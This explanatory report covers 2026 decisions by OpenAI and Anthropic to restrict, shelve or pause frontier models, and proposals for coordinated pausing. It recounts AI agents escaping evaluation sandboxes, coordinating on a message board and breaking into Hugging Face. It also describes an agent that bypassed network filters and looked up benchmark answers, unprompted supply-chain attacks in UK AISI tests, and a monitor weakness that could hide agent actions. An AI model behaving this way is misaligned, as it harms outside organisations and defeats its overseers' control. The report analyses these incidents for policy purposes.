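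The public waited about two months for a comparable model, Fable 5. Anthropic based the release on better safeguards, since no evidence had shown that the ability was less dangerous than it had seemed. The company does not appear to have published beforehand how effective the safeguards had to be, so when Amazon's researchers bypassed them within days, outsiders couldn't tell whether they had fallen short of Anthropic's own standard.

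How well a restricted release works also depends on who is given access. Officials had suspected one organisation with access to Mythos of having links to China.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber ability, the highest in its framework. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it began releasing the model.

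OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

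This is stronger evidence than a high benchmark score, because the model attacked real software and could not have remembered previously unknown flaws. OpenAI ran the tests itself, but it was reporting the two new flaws to the software's maintainers, who can confirm that they exist.

OpenAI restricted Astra's most dangerous functions while selling access to the rest. Approved organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cyber work. OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue, but did not say when it would do so or what test result would trigger the change.

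Everyone else was using the same underlying model, so the restriction was only as effective as the safeguards. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around them, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If refusals were the only safeguard and each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of getting at least one answer. The real chance should be lower, because the attacker would also have to get past OpenAI's filters and its monitoring of suspicious accounts.

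### What UK AISI found after Astra's release

OpenAI also had to show that Astra would not attack anything on its own initiative. In the test OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack, Astra never went beyond its authorised target, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol often did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

On 28 September, 25 days after the release began, UK AISI published results that ranked the two models the other way round. TNW described them in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. In simulations with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, a pre-release version of Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked either model to do this, and the targets were outside its task.

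The results of the two tests can both be correct. UK AISI counted completed attacks, which depend on a model's skill as well as its willingness to attack. If both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs, but Sol succeeded in about a fifth of its attempts and Astra in nearly all of them, the results would look much like UK AISI's even though Astra was no more inclined to attack. Astra may also have recognised that OpenAI was testing it, or learned in training to avoid that particular kind of misbehaviour without learning to stay within its task in general.

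OpenAI's perfect result did not carry over to a different test, whatever the explanation. With the classifiers on, customers might never see such an attack. The finding is more worrying for research inside the company, where staff may run models without those classifiers.

The institute had seen related behaviour before. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project. Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

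It is unclear whether OpenAI had UK AISI's results on Astra before the release. OpenAI's customers and other governments could not have taken the results into account, and the company does not appear to have withdrawn or further restricted the model afterwards.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's first pause was a smaller case. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes a model trained to work on one problem for a long time. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from the failures, changed the training, and added monitoring of whole sessions. IT Brief New Zealand reports that when OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new controls caught far more of the unwanted actions. Only OpenAI could check this result,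 and replaying known failures does not show how well the controls would catch new ones.

The attack on Hugging Face was much more serious. It began with a cyber evaluation whose agents were supposed to have no contact with each other or the internet. OpenAI later said that some of them found ways to get online through an internal server and shared these methods on an improvised message board. By 4 July their activity had caused the server to fail. The security team closed one of the routes, removed exposed passwords and keys, and later rebuilt the server, erasing the message board. OpenAI then resumed its cyber evaluations.

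Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in the company's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation would score them. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI realised four days later that its own agents were probably responsible.

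OpenAI had a warning a week before the attack, but it repaired the server without stopping the evaluations for long. It later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack.

### OpenAI's August pause

After the attack, OpenAI stopped using its frontier models in research systems wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided for each kind of work whether it could safely resume.

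On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. As far as is known, it was the first such pause in training, but the company had already paused access to the long-running model.

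According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer to gather "more evidence of alignment" from smaller runs. When the run restarted on 28 August, OpenAI said only that new safety and security requirements were in place. It did not publish the alignment results it had been waiting for, so outsiders could not tell whether it had met its original condition.

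METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, where they saw part of the monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary on 22 October, almost two months after the largest run had restarted. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what it had removed. They assessed the monitoring as it stood by 21 July, so their review can't show whether it was good enough when training resumed. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

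OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added 20% to the cost of running the models it covered, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

### Anthropic's halt in August

Anthropic had similar problems. On 30 July it announced that it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic maintained that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report.

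On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed a narrower halt. It had stopped external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. This announcement and the earlier one would have left most readers with different impressions of how worried the company was, though they don't contradict each other outright, because Anthropic could continue other work on its most capable models.

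Stopping external cyber evaluations made sense because the break-ins had happened during misconfigured evaluations. But while the halt lasted, Anthropic and outside evaluators would learn less about what new models could do. A developer that stops testing after such incidents should normally delay releases that depend on the missing results.

### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in one of its training runs got around the company's internet restrictions. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the agent's task was to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues, using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it guessed that the task came from a public benchmark and looked for the answer in the benchmark's files. It then found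 a gap in the network filters and used it to ask an outside chatbot for help.

The monitors raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. Staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, past the 30-minute limit in OpenAI's rules. The company's safety case for the run had also assumed that the model could not reach the live internet.

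OpenAI abandoned that model for good. The model's training had already penalised this kind of behaviour, so the company had some reason to doubt that more of the same training would fix it. OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It decided to resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing its defences with further attacks.

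Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, links the pause to different incidents, which OpenAI had disclosed hours earlier. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had used access keys they found to get data from the Department of Education, and had reposted information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. All of it was already public. These incidents may have added to the pressure on OpenAI, but in its own report OpenAI links the pause to the agent that got online.

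OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, without live internet access, and disclosed this publicly three weeks later, on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. OpenAI counted the pause as 11 days, starting from the incident, but it had announced the wider pause only six days before resuming.

OpenAI based its decision on tests in which teams of AI agents tried to break out of its research systems. Some succeeded by finding unknown flaws in open-source software, moving between systems and reaching the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had used. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement in which the company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our ...".

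This is useful evidence because the tests were hard enough to reveal problems. But OpenAI's conclusion does not rule out difficult routes, or easy ones that the monitors would detect. In September, the agent had hours online even though the monitors detected it. OpenAI also improved its shutdown systems, which matters at least as much as the repairs, but no outside evaluator appears to have confirmed that those systems work. The fixes that METR and Redwood had not verified came from their earlier review, so they don't bear directly on this restart.

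### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, while training was paused, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. According to KTVU, OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to weigh the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour.

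Holding back a model with that record looks sensible, but OpenAI does not appear to have published the failure rate, the tests or a condition for releasing the model later. Outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released weeks earlier, or whether OpenAI had since raised its standard to one that Astra would also have failed.

### Anthropic's delay in November

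On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no incident caused the delay. Amodei said Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard of safety.

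Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It has postponed the full internal use of one frontier model, and it must now wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei himself had recommended 60 to 90 days. Fourteen days is about ten working days, half the minimum that Charnock and colleagues proposed for the most basic outside evaluation.

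UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that during the pause Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety, monitoring and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are following. The company is also training its most sensitive models on isolated computers to make theft harder, and has dealt with more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei acknowledges that they will make up for some of the lost time.

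Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. METR's staff inside the company may be able to see whether the promised work has been done and whether the run starts early, but Anthropic has not published a measure of progress that they could use to judge its decision.

### What led to restrictions and what led to pauses

| Decision | Main evidence | Who held it | Length | Condition for ending | What outsiders could check |
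|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview limited to vetted users | Cyber ability | Anthropic and UK AISI | About two months, until Fable 5 | None known; in practice, better safeguards | UK AISI's published tests |
| GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber functions held back | Attacks on well-protected software | OpenAI | Open-ended | None published; wider access for defenders planned | The new flaws, once reported; UK AISI's later tests |
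| OpenAI's long-running model taken out of internal use | Misbehaviour that tests had missed | OpenAI | Not published | New tests, training and monitoring | OpenAI's account only |
| OpenAI's August training pause | Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI; Hugging Face detected the intrusion | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment | A summary of the monitoring as it stood by 21 July |
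| Anthropic's August halt | Probably the break-ins at three organisations | Anthropic | Several weeks for risky training environments | None known | Mainly Anthropic's account |
| OpenAI's September pause | An agent that got online during training | OpenAI | Up to 11 days | Gap closed and defences tested again | OpenAI's account only |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | OpenAI | Open-ended | None published | Press reports |
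| Anthropic's November delay | No incident | Anthropic | At least six weeks | Satisfactory progress by January | Possibly METR's future reports |

In most of these cases, capability scores led to restricted access, and incidents or bad behaviour led to a training pause. GPT-6.1 only partly fits this pattern, because OpenAI responded to its behaviour by stopping a release rather than a training run.

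Anthropic's November delay differs from the other cases because neither a capability score nor an incident prompted it. It is also the only pause that a company planned before something went wrong. Anthropic may still have been reacting to the summer's incidents, including its own, and to METR's November report on how quickly Anthropic's models were improving.

In August, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development as well as its release, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model. After 7 August, it extended its strictest monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. The break-in explains the two-week training pause, but the capability finding also slowed work inside the company.

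Where the harm would happen explains the decisions better than the type of test does. If the main danger is criminal use, the developer can restrict access to the model and continue training it. But limiting the number of customers does not stop a model's agents from breaking out of the company's own systems. A model like Astra can pose both dangers, so the developer may need to restrict its release and tighten control of its training.

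This also explains why the pauses were short. OpenAI resumed in October because it had repaired its network and monitoring, which takes days or weeks. It had not shown that its models had stopped trying to get around restrictions. That is far harder to show, so requiring it could have made the pause much longer.

Not every incident leads to a publicly known pause. Meta disclosed in August that its Muse model had broken into another company during a cyber test. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in a test in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked. Neither company is known to have paused training in response. The pattern of pausing after incidents therefore comes from two developers that chose to announce their pauses, and other companies may have paused, or decided not to, without saying so publicly.

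## Pausing together on shared evidence

OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work in 2026 without assurance that their rivals would do the same. A developer that stops alone loses time while competitors carry on with similar models, so it has a reason to doubt an alarming test result or keep it quiet. Several proposals would have developers stop or slow down together. Each developer would then have to believe evidence from a competitor, possibly one in another country.

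### Why a developer may not want to stop alone

Suppose two developers, A and B, have similar models, and tests suggest further training would be dangerous. Each can pause or continue. If only one continues, it takes business worth 4 units from the other. Each developer that continues also causes harm that costs A and B 3 units each on average, for example through lawsuits or public anger at the whole industry. These figures are illustrative.

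| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −7, B: +1 |
| **A continues** | A: +1, B: −7 | A: −6, B: −6 |

A is 1 unit better off continuing rather than pausing, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both continue and lose 6 units each, although they would have lost nothing if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI developers.

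The result depends mainly on the lead being worth more to a developer (4) than its own share of the harm it causes (3). The table leaves out harm to anyone else, such as a hospital whose network the model attacks. If liability raised the developer's share to 5, the developer would do better to pause even if its rival continued. But it would have to be more than 80% sure the danger was real, because at lower probabilities its expected loss from the harm would be less than the lead is worth.

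A promise to pause can also discourage good testing. In the table, a developer that must stop after a bad result loses 1 unit, so it gains from running a weaker test or calling the result inconclusive.

The table assumes that the developers choose only once and face no penalty for continuing. If they had agreed to pause and the penalty for cheating was 2 units, a developer would expect to lose by cheating once the chance of getting caught exceeded 50%. With a penalty of 10 units, that threshold would fall to 10%. An agreement can therefore work with imperfect monitoring if the penalties are high.

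Some developers paused on their own in 2026, so the dilemma doesn't prevent every pause. But those pauses were short, and another break-in by OpenAI's own agents would have hurt OpenAI more than its rivals. The table is a better guide to a year-long pause, or to a danger that falls mostly on people outside the company.

### The coordinated pausing scheme

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed that a dangerous finding at one company should stop related work at the others. They describe a model as failing an evaluation when it shows a dangerous ability, so taking over a test network would count as a failure. The scheme has five steps:

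1. **Test.** Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. **Stop.** When a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer pauses certain research and development. In the example case, the developer might stop training the model on hacking tasks once it could take over networks with working defences.
3. **Notify.** Other developers learn of the finding and pause related work, even if their own models have not failed.
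4. **Study.** Developers analyse the capability and put precautions in place, such as stronger barriers around the systems in which they train models.
5. **Resume.** Work restarts only when it meets agreed safety thresholds. For the example case, a threshold might be that two outside teams have failed to break out of the training systems.

In a joint pause, rivals stop too, so a company that reports a danger loses much less than if it paused alone. However, a developer that has fallen behind could use a doubtful result to stop the leader, and the leader would have a strong reason to dispute even a sound result.

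Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what makes developers pause:

| Version | What makes developers pause | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | A company can ignore the pressure, or never publish the finding |
| Agreement | Developers agree in advance on the conditions for a pause | Competition law, and no outside check on who has stopped |
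| Shared auditor | One auditor tests several developers' models, and all pause if any model fails | One mistaken test stops everybody, and competition law still applies |
| Legal requirement | The law requires developers to run evaluations and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities | Legislation is slow and doesn't bind foreign companies |

A voluntary joint pause would have some public support. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. But people who want slower progress in general may not put pressure on a particular company over a technical finding.

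One practical problem with the scheme is deciding what counts as related work. A model may learn to attack networks mainly through ordinary programming training. If "related work" means only training on hacking tasks, a rival could continue its programming training and reach the same ability. If it includes all programming training, every developer would have to stop improving one of its most valuable products because of a competitor's test. Developers could reduce disputes over the definition by listing the covered activities in advance and letting a neutral body rule on unclear cases within a day or two.

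Alaga and Schuett thought the scheme was promising but saw competition law as a particular obstacle. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, including price fixing and simple limits on output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output, and a safety argument would then be unlikely to save it. Developers would face much less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable, but that would not resolve the dilemma.

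*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raised the same problem in June, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated and verified pause. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight, so developers would need the government's involvement and possibly a new law. Such a law could limit the exemption to pauses that follow a confirmed test result and end on a fixed date, which would make it harder for companies to use safety as an excuse to restrict competition. A pause ordered by law would largely avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying a statute instead of making a deal.

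### Pacing proposals in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including some senior executives, published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). "Automated AI development" means using AI systems to build better ones. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the signatories wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate pause.

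OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its language. The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone, Axios reported.

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further and argued for slowing down now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons. AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of badly behaved agents could do. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even one or two extra years for safety research, he argued, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

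1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that METR now has at Anthropic, so that others can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. **Coordination between democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where competition law requires it.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify them.

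Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should continue training but take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm that they are safe. Holland & Knight suggest that the second step could use capability checkpoints. For example, a model that could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate would have to pass agreed safety tests before its developer went further. This is close to the 2023 scheme, except that a finding about one company's model would not automatically stop the others.

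The leaders of three rival companies responded favourably, but only OpenAI is known to have made a specific commitment. Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised to adopt the first step. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this does not commit him to any policy. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also expressed support.

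In November Amodei proposed turning these ideas into law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists measures such as safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further and government power to block unsafe models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei had not said whether he would want a pause that included everyone. His answer matters for any joint scheme, because better verification could make a pause feasible but would not persuade someone who thinks a pause is undesirable.

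Fist, Khan and colleagues made a more cautious proposal in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They were unsure whether the benefits of pacing would outweigh its disadvantages, so they recommended preparing for it but not starting yet. The government would set thresholds for when automated AI research becomes dangerous. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. If the alarm turned out to be false, this would do less harm than a full pause.

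### The case against a joint slowdown

President Trump rejected Amodei's call. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." His administration has repeatedly argued that American companies must stay ahead of China. A slowdown would also be economically difficult for any government, according to Axios, because about 40% of the value of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

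The argument about China is a strong objection to an American pause that China doesn't join, since Chinese developers could use the time to catch up, but a weaker objection to a joint pause that each country could verify. Its strength also depends on the size of the American lead, because a six-month delay is less risky for a country that is two years ahead than for one that is three months ahead.

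The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect an American monopoly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei had also backed restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China, which gave the accusation some basis. A Chinese official would therefore want proof that American companies had slowed down before accepting limits on Chinese ones.

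Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, objected for a different reason. He argued that developers don't need a joint agreement because each already has good reasons to be careful. He said that people won't use agents that disregard their instructions, and that companies are liable for the harm their systems cause. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, and had not asked competitors to wait. Zuckerberg also supported independent evaluators, and said that companies could reduce the danger by using most of their computing power to serve customers. Nvidia's Jensen Huang likewise expected market pressure to hold companies to account, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

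In terms of the payoff table, Zuckerberg thinks a developer's own share of the harm is larger than the value of the lead. That is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as an agent that deletes their files. It is much less plausible for a model that helps someone start an epidemic, because most of the victims would not be customers and the damages could exceed everything the company owns. Meta's delay also concerned a release, and delaying a release is usually a smaller sacrifice than stopping the training of the next model.

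A pause by most developers could still reduce the risk without Meta, but it would be hard to maintain because each of them would lose more business to Meta the longer it lasted. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) went too far in arguing in October that Meta's progress had ended any hope of a joint slowdown. Amodei proposes regulating every American frontier developer, including those that don't want to cooperate.

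Such regulation might also protect the companies that ask for it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that large companies could afford to comply with the new requirements while start-ups could not. A rule that applied only to models above a high level of capability would answer part of this objection, but would still make it harder for a new company to catch up with the leaders.

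### What evidence a rival would accept

A rival will want evidence that the danger is real before it pauses. Once it has paused, it will also want evidence that the others have done the same, and few kinds of evidence can establish both.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it would reveal | What a dishonest party could fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results the rival can reproduce on its own model | The danger is real | The method, and perhaps the tasks and prompts | The rival could make a weak attempt and report that it found nothing |
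| Tests by a body that both sides trust | The danger is real, and later that the safeguards work | The model's abilities and weaknesses, but only to that body | The developer could submit a weaker model, or one trained to hide the ability |
| Checks on computing use | Others have stopped large training runs | Where the chips are and how busy they are | A developer could use unregistered chips, or report training as ordinary customer use |

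Reproduction works best between companies with similar models. If a rival repeated the test in the example case and its own model took over a similar network, the rival would not have to trust the developer. If the rival's model failed, the rival might have elicited its abilities poorly, especially since it would prefer not to find this one. The developer's government might forbid sharing the method with a foreign state, whose hackers could also use it.

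A trusted tester could keep the method secret from both sides. American developers might accept UK AISI or METR as the tester. However, The American Conservative alleges that METR has financial and personal ties to Anthropic, and a rival developer could object on the same grounds. The United States and China have no obvious tester, since China does not belong to the international network of testing institutes. The two governments could instead form a joint team that tests models on isolated computers and reports only whether each model crossed an agreed threshold.

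The testers would also need to know that the developer was using the model they had tested. They could calculate a cryptographic hash of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and later compare it with the hash of the model in use. The hashes would reveal almost nothing about the model, but they could not show whether the developer had a more dangerous one elsewhere.

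Checks on computing hardware could help to detect an undeclared training run. Belfield describes a system in which the largest data centres would send auditors regular, anonymised reports on how their chips are used. The auditors would also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditors would learn whether the chip is in use, but not what it is calculating. Inspectors could then visit to check that nobody had tampered with the chips, much as international inspectors visit chemical plants.

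Suppose a developer secretly uses 10% of its registered chips for training. If auditors challenge 50 random chips, and every chip in secret use fails to answer, the chance of missing them all is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. If the developer uses only 1% of its chips, the chance rises to 61%, and the auditors would need about 300 challenges to bring it down to 5%. Random challenges therefore make large violations easy to detect, but only on chips the auditors know about.

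These checks are better suited to a pause in all large training runs than to a pause in "related work", because a chip training a hacking agent looks much like one training a customer-service agent. They also rely on frontier training needing huge, visible data centres. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less useful if developers learned to train strong models with less computing power or to spread the training over many sites. Fist and colleagues want the United States to speed up research on verification between "mutually distrustful parties", which suggests the technology isn't yet ready for such an agreement.

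### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators faced a similar dispute in March 2019. An Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March, killing 157 people, less than five months after another 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia. China grounded the model the next day, and European regulators followed on 12 March. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, said it had seen no evidence that justified a grounding.

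On 13 March Canada grounded the aircraft after its experts saw satellite data suggesting that the two flights had followed similar paths. The FAA did the same a few hours later, citing the satellite data and evidence from the crash site. The regulators had applied different standards of proof to the same event, but they agreed once they had data that did not depend on Boeing. Ethiopia sent the flight recorders to French investigators instead of American ones.

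Other regulators also decided for themselves when flights could resume. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020, and the European regulator cleared it in January 2021 after its own review. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023.

AI developers and governments could copy some of this. A rival should find it easier to accept evidence from someone other than the developer, such as Hugging Face's own records of the July attack. Governments could also share the evidence for a pause but decide separately when to end the pause.

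The 737 MAX grounding differed from a coordinated AI pause in its evidence, its enforcement and the companies it affected. Two aircraft had already crashed, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to give a warning before anyone is hurt. Each country could ban the 737 MAX from its own airspace, and anyone could see that the aircraft were on the ground, but no country can ban a training run abroad, and outsiders can't easily see whether it has stopped. The grounding also applied only to Boeing's aircraft, so Airbus continued to build and sell its own. Under coordinated pausing, Airbus would also have had to stop related work because of the fault in Boeing's aircraft.
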